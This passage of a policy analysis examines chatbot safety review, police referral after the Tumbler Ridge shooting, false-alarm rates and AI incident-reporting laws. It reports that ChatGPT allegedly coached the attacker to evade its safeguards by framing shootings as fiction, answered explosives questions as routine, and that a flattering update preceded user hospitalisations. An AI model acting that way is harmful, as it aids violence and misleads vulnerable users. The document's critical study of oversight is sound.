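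The judge ran only once, after the 129 days were over, which is a more serious problem for anyone copying the method. The foundation corrected its crisis instructions within days of the analysis, but by then a conversation from the first week had gone unreviewed for four months. The hospital could run its judge every night and have specialists read 25 of the "good" conversations each month. The specialists would still read 100 conversations over four months, but they might find the first wrong drug within weeks.

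## Human review and police referral after Tumbler Ridge (2026)

A reviewer who reads what may be a plan for a shooting has to choose between closing the case, banning the user and referring the case to the police. OpenAI had such a case in June 2025 and did not refer it.

### A flag in June, an attack in February

Over several days, a user in British Columbia described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT, and OpenAI's software flagged the account. About a dozen employees discussed the messages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Some saw signs of possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but the managers decided against it. The company's rule required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI concluded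 that the messages did not meet it and closed the account.

The user then opened a second account. OpenAI had software meant to catch banned users who come back, but the company found the second account only after the attacker's name became public.

On 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old shooter killed her mother and younger brother at home in the small town of Tumbler Ridge. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) recounts that she then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. At least 25 other people were wounded.

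Survivors and witnesses have sued OpenAI for negligence. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) covers a separate suit by British Columbia's government over the failure to warn the police. NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026) describes filings that a court released on 8 December. The plaintiffs allege that between June and February the shooter asked ChatGPT over 100 questions about explosives and altering her weapons, and that it treated them as routine. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, citing its users' constitutional right to receive information and ideas.

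If the plaintiffs are right, the two accounts exposed different faults. The software flagged the first account and people read the messages, so the failure was the managers' decision in June, which a better classifier would not have changed. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have been looking at the second account, and better reviewers would not have helped because it never reached them.

### The letter to Canadian ministers

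Canada's AI minister summoned OpenAI to Ottawa two weeks after the attack, and ministers left the meeting "disappointed". Two days later, on 26 February, Ann O'Leary, the company's vice-president for global policy, wrote to them, disclosing the second account and promising better detection of returning users, direct contacts with the Canadian police and periodic checks on the thresholds that OpenAI's software uses. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* quotes her letter as saying that OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referring users to police "several months ago", so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it would now refer the account it had banned in June.

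That last claim is hard to assess, because the company already knew the outcome when it made it. Almost any rule looks as if it would have caught a case that its writers had in mind. A fairer test would mix the June conversations with several hundred others that led to nothing, and give them all to reviewers who don't know which is which. The new criteria would be a clear improvement if they picked out the June account and three others, but if they picked out 300 others, OpenAI would be referring 300 people whose conversations led to nothing in order to refer the one that mattered. The letter doesn't include the number of other old cases the company would now refer.

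The word "imminent" causes a further problem. The attack came more than seven months after the ban, so the managers who saw no imminent attack in June may well have been right. A rule that covers only the next few days misses someone who is months away from acting, and the company often has only one chance to look, since it closes the account afterwards. OpenAI still used the word in April 2026, when it said that it notifies the police of an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Unless the company now reads "imminent" much more broadly than its usual meaning, it would have trouble justifying the referral that it says it would make.

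The hospital group could deal with this by judging separately whether a threat is credible and whether it is imminent. Someone banned from the chatbot may still intend to carry out a threat, so when reviewers find one credible but not imminent, they could require a second review a month later, including a check on whether the person has returned under another name.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge in April that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

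### How a flag becomes a call to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, sets out the process in more detail than the company had given before.

1. Software looks for signs of trouble in what users write and do. It includes classifiers, models that reason about a conversation, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known material.
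2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged conversation in context, including the text around it and any pattern over time. The reviewer can dismiss the case or give it a low priority, find a violation, or escalate.
3. For a serious violation, OpenAI closes the account, may ban the user's other accounts and tries to stop new ones.
4. A small share of cases go to a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the overall risk using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.
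5. If the investigators find an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police.
6. Users can appeal against enforcement decisions, and OpenAI reviews the appeals.

Users can appeal decisions such as a ban, but OpenAI describes no way to contest a police referral, and getting an account back does little for someone police have already visited. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes an appeal for people who build their own versions of ChatGPT. These builders can also edit their version to remove the problem, but a user can't fix a police report in a similar way.

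There are also few options between banning a user and referring them to the police. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get an alert if the teenager seems to be in acute distress, but they can't see the conversation. In April, OpenAI was about to let adults name a trusted contact. Both features are meant mainly for users who need support. When a young person writes about shooting others, calling a parent might sometimes be a better first step than calling the police, although the first victim at Tumbler Ridge was the attacker's mother.

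OpenAI has also worked on how ChatGPT responds before any reviewer is involved. It reports that ChatGPT's temporary notes about earlier warning signs improved safe responses by 52 per cent in tests about harm to others. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. That may be accurate enough to make a chatbot more careful, but not for a reviewer who reads the notes instead of the conversation, because one invented detail about a gun could send police to somebody's door.

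The April description does not include the number of reviewers, a deadline for any stage or an error rate. In August 2025 OpenAI had described the reviewers as "a small team". Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. One member of the group, Sarah, used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living.

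ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, so flagging only one in 10,000 each week would produce 90,000 cases, which makes a review backlog plausible. A backlog is more dangerous here than in a queue of ordinary complaints, because a late referral to police may do no more good than no referral.

### Anthropic's two calls

Anthropic discloses less about its process, but two of its referrals became public in 2026. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) collects the press reports. In one case, a user told Claude on a Friday afternoon in August that he had bought a rifle, and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. The company notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned him. He told a local newspaper that he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him.

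Six weeks later, a woman in Florida told Claude she would shoot up the local sheriff's office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, human reviewers read them, and the company reported them. Deputies arrested her at home, and she now faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary.

Nobody can tell from these accounts whether either person was dangerous, but the timing in the first case is easier to judge. Almost four days passed between the threat and the call, across a weekend. That was a long time to wait if Anthropic thought the man might act at once. If it didn't think so, it was applying a looser test than "imminent". Perhaps nobody read the message until Monday. A company that promises to act on urgent threats needs reviewers working nights and weekends.

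Brinsa criticizes Anthropic's policies for stating what the company may do but not who decides, how fast, by what threshold, or what happens to conversations that aren't referred to police. Brinsa does not argue that the company should have kept quiet. OpenAI at least publishes the wording of its threshold, so outsiders can argue about whether a case met it. The first of Anthropic's two known referrals concerned a threat to its own staff. Any employer would report that, but users learn little from it about how the company treats threats against strangers.

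### Five hundred flags and five dangerous conversations

Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when the problem it detects is rare. Suppose one in 10,000 of the hospital chatbot's conversations reveals a real danger to another person, or five of the 50,000 in a week. The software catches 90 per cent of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, so it flags four or five dangerous conversations and about 500 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are really dangerous, is 0.9 per cent.

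Further stages of review can correct much of this. The table shows the results if a first reviewer and then an investigator each forward 90 per cent of the dangerous cases they receive and 5 per cent of the harmless ones.

| Stage | Dangerous conversations left | Harmless conversations left | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 5 | 49,995 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the software | 4.5 | 500 | 0.9% |
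| Escalated by the reviewer | 4.05 | 25 | 14% |
| Confirmed by the investigator | 3.6 | 1.25 | 74% |

At the end, about three out of four confirmed cases are real, but the hospital misses another tenth of the real ones with each added stage. The table's figures are also optimistic, because they are calculated as if the errors were independent. If the software mistakes a violent short story for a real case, both readers may make the same mistake.

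Far fewer than one in 10,000 people will carry out an attack. If 90 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, or one in ten million, were to attack somebody in the coming months, the same error rates as in the hospital example would give a very different result. The software would flag nine million harmless users, the reviewer would escalate 450,000 of them, and the investigator would confirm 22,500, along with about 66 of the 90 future attackers. Only about one referral in 340 would concern a real attacker.

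OpenAI's real error rates are surely different, and a company would never send 22,500 reports a week. It would demand stronger evidence first, which is the purpose of a test such as "credible and imminent", so the test isn't simply a sign of indifference. But the conversation often doesn't contain the evidence that would separate the 66 from the rest.

The police may hold some of this information. They had visited the Tumbler Ridge attacker's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it, according to the filings that NPR describes. OpenAI separately knew about the attacker's messages. If such a police record is 20 times as common among future attackers as among other people the company refers, finding one would raise the chance that a referred person is a future attacker from one in 340 to about one in 18. This is a strong reason to treat a referral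 as a question to the police rather than an accusation. The drawback is that officers would concentrate on people who had already had a mental health crisis, and 17 out of 18 of them would have planned nothing.

### What a lower threshold costs

Now suppose that a company investigates 1,000 accounts in a year, and ten belong to people who will attack someone. Nobody has published the real numbers, so these are invented:

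| The company calls the police when | Attackers referred | Attackers missed | Innocent people referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| the user names a target, a weapon and a time | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| an attack seems credible and imminent | 4 | 6 | 30 |
| an attack seems credible, whenever it might happen | 8 | 2 | 200 |
| the account broke the rules on violence | 9 | 1 | 700 |

Moving from the second rule to the third adds four attackers and 170 innocent people, while moving from the third to the fourth adds one attacker and 500 innocent people. The first few steps down add relatively few innocent people for each attacker, but later steps add many more because the stricter rules already include the clearest cases.

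A referral doesn't always prevent an attack either. If the police stop one in four of the attackers they hear about, the step from "imminent" to "credible" exposes 170 innocent people for each attack it prevents, and the last step exposes 2,000.

Whether 170 is too many depends on what happens to them. A short visit from a local officer who knows the family is a small imposition if it helps protect a school full of children. Sending armed officers at night is harder to justify, as is a felony charge over something the person considered a diary entry. In a country where the police arrest government critics, the same reporting rule could do far more harm than good. A company with users around the world can't sensibly set a single reporting threshold without considering which police force will receive the report.

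OpenAI could fill in part of this table. It has published its total number of referrals, but that figure doesn't show how many of the people referred were attackers and how many were innocent. The company would have to ask the police what became of each case and check whether the people behind known attacks had used ChatGPT.

### Readers who see mostly false alarms

The calculations assumed that a reviewer recognises 90 per cent of dangerous cases, but people do worse when such cases are rare. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for a tool. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. About one in 100 of the hospital's flags is real, so if reading conversations works anything like searching images, its reviewers would miss more than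 one of the week's four or five dangerous cases.

Human reviewers may also rely too much on the software. A 2023 experiment in the journal Radiology asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82 to 46 per cent. Judging whether a threat is serious is a different task, but a reviewer who sees "violence: 3 per cent" above a conversation probably reads it less carefully too.

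Reviewers also disagree with each other. Disagreement was common even among clinicians who rated simulated conversations about suicide, and the dozen OpenAI employees also disagreed in June 2025. Some of the disagreement comes from the material being reviewed. According to The Canadian Press, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised the attacker on getting around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction. A reviewer therefore can't dismiss a violent scene just because the user calls it a story, even though most people who write violent stories are only writing fiction.

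Two of these problems are fairly easy to remedy. The hospital can hide the software's score until the reviewer has recorded a judgment. It can also mix invented dangerous conversations into the queue, as airports insert fake weapons into scanner images. If it adds 25 a week to about 500 real flags, reviewers see a dangerous case about once in 18 conversations instead of once in 112, and the hospital learns how many they miss. Without such tests, finding out would take years because real cases are so rare. To address disagreement, a second reviewer should judge every case the first found difficult, without seeing the first verdict.

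The work also harms some of the people who do it. PC Gamer's *To make an AI chat bot behave* reports that Kenyan workers who had labelled graphic text to train OpenAI's filters told Time that it had left them "mentally scarred". OpenAI had signed the contracts, worth about $200,000, in late 2021. The workers' employer, Sama, said they could see therapists individually or in groups at any time, but the workers interviewed said they had only group sessions. People who review live conversations face an additional strain because the user may still be in danger, and a wrong decision may turn up in the news months later. The hospital should limit the hours that anyone spends on violent material and record who has actually used the counselling, since Sama's workers evidently didn't get everything it said it offered.

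### When human oversight reassures too much

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, has made the most direct case against relying on human reviewers. In 2022 he examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. He found that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. They follow bad recommendations, override good ones, and seldom know which is which. He also found that the requirement makes things worse, because it gives officials a reason to adopt software they would otherwise have to reject. When the software fails, the clerk who was supposed to catch the mistake gets the blame.

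His argument applies closely to the chatbot companies. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how often its reviewers are right, so outsiders can't judge how well review by "trained personnel" who read "in context" works as a safeguard. If the team is too small to read its cases in time, as the Pulitzer Center article suggests, the review offers little protection.

Human review partly worked in the Tumbler Ridge case. Some of the employees who read the messages saw the danger, but their managers overruled them, so the fault lay in who had the power to decide. Even imperfect review is much better than having no reviewers, which would leave a choice between acting on 500 flags, 495 of them false, and acting on none.

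Green could accept most of this, because he doesn't propose removing human reviewers. He wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the task and that the planned oversight works in tests, and he wants the public to have a say. For a chatbot company, the equivalent would be to publish how many planted test cases its reviewers miss. This is a reasonable demand, because a company that tests its models on thousands of simulated conversations can also test its reviewers on a few hundred.

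### The case for privacy

Soon after the attack, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist argued against making companies report more. His *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* begins by distinguishing what a chatbot says from what its users say. A law can require safer answers without anybody watching users. But a company that is liable for failing to report what people type has to monitor them more closely and report whenever it is in doubt. The same reasoning would presumably extend to emails, text messages and documents stored online, and so to nearly everything people write.

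A low threshold for police referral could harm patients who use the hospital's chatbot. For example, a mother with obsessive-compulsive disorder may have unwanted thoughts of harming her baby, which horrify her and are a symptom of her illness rather than a plan. If she asks the chatbot about them and a police officer comes to her house, she is unlikely to ask again, and others who hear about it may not ask either. Some people who do want to hurt others would also stop writing, and nobody could then steer them towards help. No study in this dispute has measured how many would stop, but a low threshold could catch fewer attackers than a higher one by driving them away.

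Geist admits that, in hindsight, a report would have done more good than a ban. He would judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it. He would require companies to publish their standards for escalation and yearly totals of their disclosures to the police and governments. If the standards proved too strict, the government could develop uniform ones.

Many users do not know that anyone reads their conversations. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reports from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read huge numbers of real ChatGPT prompts, and sometimes whole conversations. The contractors rate and criticise the answers to help OpenAI improve its models. Some of this work also serves safety, because it is meant to make ChatGPT less flattering. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but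 it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. One person who works with the prompts did not think users could imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

Project Lily and the safety team read conversations for different purposes, and a hospital should keep the two apart. Someone who rates answers for clarity doesn't need to know whose conversation it is, but a safety reviewer may have to find out. Far fewer people should therefore have that access, and the software should record each use. Patients should learn about both kinds of reading from a sentence on the screen before they type anything, rather than having to find it in a policy document.

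Courts can also make conversations public. On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered the release of most of the attacker's chat logs, with redactions for weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, the police investigation and the Stored Communications Act, an American law that prohibits the disclosure of users' electronic communications. The judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, and noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy. There were good reasons to release these logs, but the ruling suggests that the law may not protect a chat as it protects an e-mail.

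### The case for a duty to warn

Therapists have faced a version of this problem for half a century. In 1976 California's supreme court ruled, in the case of Tatiana Tarasoff, that a therapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The patient had told a university psychologist that he meant to kill Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and he killed her. The case also shows that a call to the police may achieve little.

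The argument for extending such a duty to chatbot companies is strongest when someone has already read the messages. The account's owner had lost her privacy by the time a dozen OpenAI employees were discussing her account, and keeping the police out did not restore it. It only meant that the police, who could have visited her, did not know about the threat. The employees who did know were strangers in another country with no way to visit her.

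British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said the case showed that "these companies cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", especially when they face no consequences for failures. Referring an innocent person may lose a company a customer and bring bad publicity, while referring nobody usually has no repercussions because few threats lead to an attack. Eby called for one national threshold for all companies. Taylor Owen, a member of the Canadian government's expert panel on online safety, objected to using the threat of a law to make companies improve voluntarily. He told Osman (2026), in *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols*, that regulation is needed "to ensure compliance, not to incentivize it". Canada's privacy law did not require private companies to report troubling behaviour to the police.

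Geist and Eby disagree less than it seems, since both want standards that are public and the same for everyone. They differ mostly on how low the threshold should be and whether companies should be liable. The effect of a reporting duty depends largely on what triggers it. If a company had to report what its software could have found, it would scan everything and report far too much, as Geist fears. If it had to report only what its own reviewers had judged to be a credible threat, it would have no new reason to search. This narrower duty would probably have covered the June conversations, provided that the law let the employees who read them, rather than senior managers, make that judgment.

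The duty has one serious weakness, because a company could avoid it by reading less. A regulator would therefore need to know how many flags the company raises, how many its staff read, and how long they take. Without those figures, a law could end up punishing only the companies that read their flags.

So far the authorities have had trouble getting basic information from OpenAI. In February, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked the company for its policies and practices and for records of the attacker's interactions with its applications, but the company did not comply. The commissioner's office opened an investigation in June and ordered OpenAI to produce the material in September. OpenAI went to court to challenge the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

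## Reporting duties and outside audit (2025–2026)

British Columbia's privacy commissioner had to demand OpenAI's records, but a reporting law requires companies to report to the authorities without being asked. In November 2025, Wei and Heim found only four jurisdictions with such a law for general-purpose AI: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. New York adopted one a month later.

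Reporting laws can serve different purposes. Companies in China have had to report "illegal content" to the government since August 2023, a requirement at least as useful for censorship as for safety. The European and American laws focus on harm, but they would not cover most chatbot failures of recent years.

### The laws as they stand in December 2026

The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report incidents. Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes systems used for recruitment, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Few public chatbots count as high-risk, so Article 55 matters more for them.

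The European Commission's consultation notice *AI Act* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date for Article 73. In July 2026, the European Union adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which postpones the rules that define high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Omnibus does not postpone Article 73, or Article 72, which requires providers to monitor high-risk systems in use. But until the definition applies, probably no system falls under either article.

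According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by then are exempt unless they are substantially modified, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A chatbot might not stay exempt for long, because its provider will eventually retire the underlying model and a regulator could well treat the replacement as a substantial modification.

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the Omnibus did not change the duties for general-purpose models. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay" but sets no specific deadlines. Those are in the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply.

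California passed SB 53 and SB 243 in autumn 2025. SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which can keep up a human-like relationship with a user. New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53. An early version set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, but the final version adopts California's definition instead (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026).

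| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 72 (little effect before December 2027) | Providers of high-risk systems | A monitoring plan, as part of the system's technical documentation | Ready before release | The provider's own files, for authorities to inspect | No general duty to publish |
| AI Act, Article 73 (little effect before December 2027) | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 2 days for irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 for a death; 15 for the rest | National authority, or the EU's AI Office if one company makes both model and system | No general duty to publish |
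| AI Act, Article 55, with the code (in force) | Providers of the most capable models | Serious incidents | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for the rest | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Reports stay confidential |
| SB 53 (took effect in January 2026) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
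| SB 243 (took effect in January 2026) | Operators of companion chatbots | Number of referrals to crisis services; procedures for suicidal users | Yearly from July 2027 | California's Office of Suicide Prevention | Data on the office's website |
| RAISE Act (due to take effect in January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Yearly reports by that office |

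The AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

California's "critical safety incident" is much narrower and covers only these events:

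- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk leads to harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

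### What a company has to write down

A first report under the code covers when the incident began and ended, who suffered what harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its role. It also describes the company's response and any action the company recommends to the authorities. The company can add the root cause and related patterns, such as data on near misses, later. It updates an unresolved case every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Reporting in stages suits chatbots because staff often know how a user was harmed long before they know why the model gave its answer.

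The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Sidhu and colleagues object that the Commission does not define the "end date" of an incident. For the flattering version of ChatGPT, the end date could be the day OpenAI completed the rollback or the day the last user it had misled recovered, perhaps months later.

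The deadlines start when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a company that doesn't look for incidents will rarely miss one. Software won't find every incident; in one study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of them. The code therefore requires signatories to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users and the businesses that build on their models how to report incidents.

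Those businesses are likely to hear about harm first. Wei and Heim cite a European poll in which consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81 per cent of the time, the manufacturer 26 per cent and the government 10 per cent. If the hospital group's chatbot harms a patient, the family will probably call the hospital, and the AI company's deadline may not start until the hospital passes the complaint on.

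The code also requires companies to keep their documentation of each incident for at least five years, but this rule doesn't help if the company has already deleted the conversation.

One provision of Article 73 could delay a rollback. Before informing the authorities, a provider may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect later study of the causes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists software updates, configuration changes and modified log files among the alterations to consider. The law accepts an incomplete first report, so staff can store a copy of the faulty version and its logs, send the authority a few lines and roll back within the hour, rather than leave a dangerous version online to preserve evidence.

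### Three failures and the legal definitions

Air Canada's wrong refund rule, the suicide of a user after months of conversation, and the flattering ChatGPT update were all serious enough to make international news. This is how the laws would treat similar events today, or once they apply:

| Event | Article 73 | Article 55 and the code | SB 53 and RAISE Act | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot misstates a refund rule and a customer loses C$650 | No report | No report | No report | No report; customer-service bots are exempt |
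| A user dies by suicide after long conversations | Report only if the chatbot is a high-risk system | Report within 10 days if the company finds or reasonably suspects that its model contributed | No report | The death doesn't count; referrals to crisis services do |
| An update flatters users and the company withdraws it within days | No report | No report on the update; report within 15 days on any serious harm it led to | No report | No report |

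An airline's customer-service chatbot is not a high-risk system, and even if it were, Jake Moffatt's loss would not count as serious. Under the Commission's draft, damage to property is serious only if it leaves the property unusable for its purpose and exceeds 5 per cent of the purchase price. Moffatt lost 40 per cent of the price of the tickets, but the tickets were still usable. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes consumer protection, so a lawyer might argue that the chatbot's wrong answer infringed a right. But the draft counts only significant interference with rights "on a large scale". Misinforming 20,000 passengers might qualify, but the airline would need to have counted them.

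The suicide comes closest to what the European drafters had in mind. Under the draft guidance, an AI system causes harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without the system's failure. Indirect causes count, such as a wrong analysis of a scan that leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. Harm from misuse counts only if the misuse was foreseeable.

Under this test, OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine broke its terms of use would matter little, because a company should expect teenagers to get around filters. The cause is harder to determine if, as OpenAI also argues, his suicidal thoughts began before he used ChatGPT. But the code's signatories must report as soon as they suspect a causal link "with reasonable likelihood", so a company might have to report a death to the AI Office while denying in court that it caused the death. Raine died in April 2025, before this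 duty began.

Companies have some room to disagree about what they must report. The draft guidance covers only high-risk systems, and Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves open.

In California and New York, a single suicide is far below the catastrophic threshold. A developer that could have switched a model off at any time has not lost control of it in the usual sense. The 24-hour deadline applies only to events that count as critical safety incidents, so it creates no duty to tell the police about a user who threatens a shooting.

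SB 243 directly concerns suicide, but the yearly count of crisis referrals it requires could mislead. By OpenAI's account, ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. If those messages counted as referrals, they would all be added to the total, which would not include his death. A rising total could mean that the chatbot responds better, that more users are in danger, or that it keeps repeating the same advice to people it isn't helping.

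Whether the flattering update counts as a serious incident depends on whether someone can trace a serious harm to it. The Commission's draft counts a hospital stay as serious harm to health, as well as a psychological disease that keeps someone from significant activities such as day-to-day functioning. Some of the nine hospitalisations that The New York Times found might therefore qualify today. But the company would have to learn of a user's illness and match it to the right conversations and chatbot version. Without such a match, the event is at most a near miss, which signatories mention only if they report a related incident.

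Under California's rule about deception, a developer may have to report a model that deceives the developer's staff, even if nobody is harmed. The definition doesn't cover a model that tells millions of users what they want to hear, because that behavior isn't aimed at getting around the developer's controls.

### The same death on two forms

If the hospital group were in the EU, it might not know which authority to tell about a patient's death. Suppose the chatbot offers a routine appointment to a man with chest pain, and he dies. The chatbot is probably not a high-risk system if it only books appointments, but it would be if it decides how urgently emergency patients need care. In that case, its provider would have ten days to report the death under Article 73.

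If the chatbot also counts as a medical device, the death must be reported to the medical device authorities under separate rules, and Article 73 then covers only infringements of fundamental rights. Whether and how the death must be reported therefore depends heavily on the purpose the provider has declared for the chatbot. A line in the documents such as "not intended for emergencies" could remove the case from the reporting system.

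The hospital can settle this in advance by adding a column to its hazard register that lists, for each serious hazard, the authority to notify, the deadline and the person responsible for reporting. It should also check beforehand whether the chatbot meets the definition of a medical device, so that staff don't have to do this after a death.

### How low the threshold should be

The Commission defends its narrow definition on the grounds that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that require no action. For example, if 200 hospitals each ran a chatbot that gave 25 dangerous answers a week, and the law required a report on every one, the authority would receive 5,000 reports a week. At an hour per report, it would need about 170 people to read them.

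Yet a high threshold excludes most of the incidents an authority could learn from. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm, and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. Small harms can also add up. If a chatbot's wrong advice on benefits costs 50,000 people £20 each, they lose £1 million in total, but no single loss is large enough to report. Sidhu and colleagues cite researchers who want reporting to be mandatory for all incidents and near misses, partly to catch such harms.

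A compromise would be to require hospitals to report each serious incident in full and submit only regular counts of the rest, by type and model version. An authority could read the counts from 200 hospitals in an afternoon. The counts would be comparable only if the hospitals searched equally hard for incidents, so each hospital would also need to report how many conversations its staff had checked.

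Vague wording makes a reporting threshold easier to evade, wherever it is set. Wei and Heim describe American data-breach laws that exempted encrypted data, which companies used even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this gap, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1 per cent. For chatbots, the obvious gap is how to count a repeated fault. A company could avoid reporting a large incident by counting 20,000 copies of the same wrong answer as 20,000 small ones.

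### Public reports or confidential ones

Almost none of this reporting will reach the public in detail. Article 55 makes the information confidential (SpringLex, 2024), and SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The code requires signatories to publish at most summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, with sensitive parts removed.

Some of this secrecy is justified. A report on a suicide contains private conversations of someone who can no longer object to their release, and others could use a report on a successful attack to repeat it. Confidentiality may also make people more candid. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected their reports from use in court.

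Companies may behave differently from those individuals when deciding whether to volunteer information. When American railways copied the confidential scheme for pilots, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Mandatory reporting with consequences seems to have worked better in computer security, where requiring companies to notify state attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1 per cent, possibly because companies became more careful. Wei and Heim conclude that one system can rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the threat of a fine discourages the reports that others could learn from. They suggest separate systems, with the one for learning run by a body that has no power to punish.

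Secrecy also prevents other deployers from acting on known hazards. If an AI company receives and shares a report that its model caused an injury by confusing two heart medicines, every other hospital that rents the model could block the topic that day. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that existing regulators could often deal with the risks that incident reports reveal without new powers over AI. A medicines regulator, for example, can do this only if someone passes the report on.

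The authority can publish the model version, the type of fault, the harm and the correction while keeping the conversation, the victim's identity and the method of an attack confidential. A deployer needs little more than these published details to protect its own users. The EU already separates public from confidential information to some extent. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office must publish its decisions on non-compliance in the cases it supervises, including the company's name and any penalty.

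### The fear of being sued

Companies worry that a report to a regulator will be used against them in a lawsuit. The Commission's position is that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* leaves open whether this will hold in practice, and the Commission's position does not bind a jury in California.

Companies also fear that their internal records could be used against them. A row in a hazard register is evidence that somebody knew of a danger and, if its residual score is 3, that the company accepted it. Wei and Heim warn that companies may deliberately keep less documentation for this reason. A hospital that did this would lose records it needs to find its own faults and would have trouble showing a court that it had taken reasonable care.

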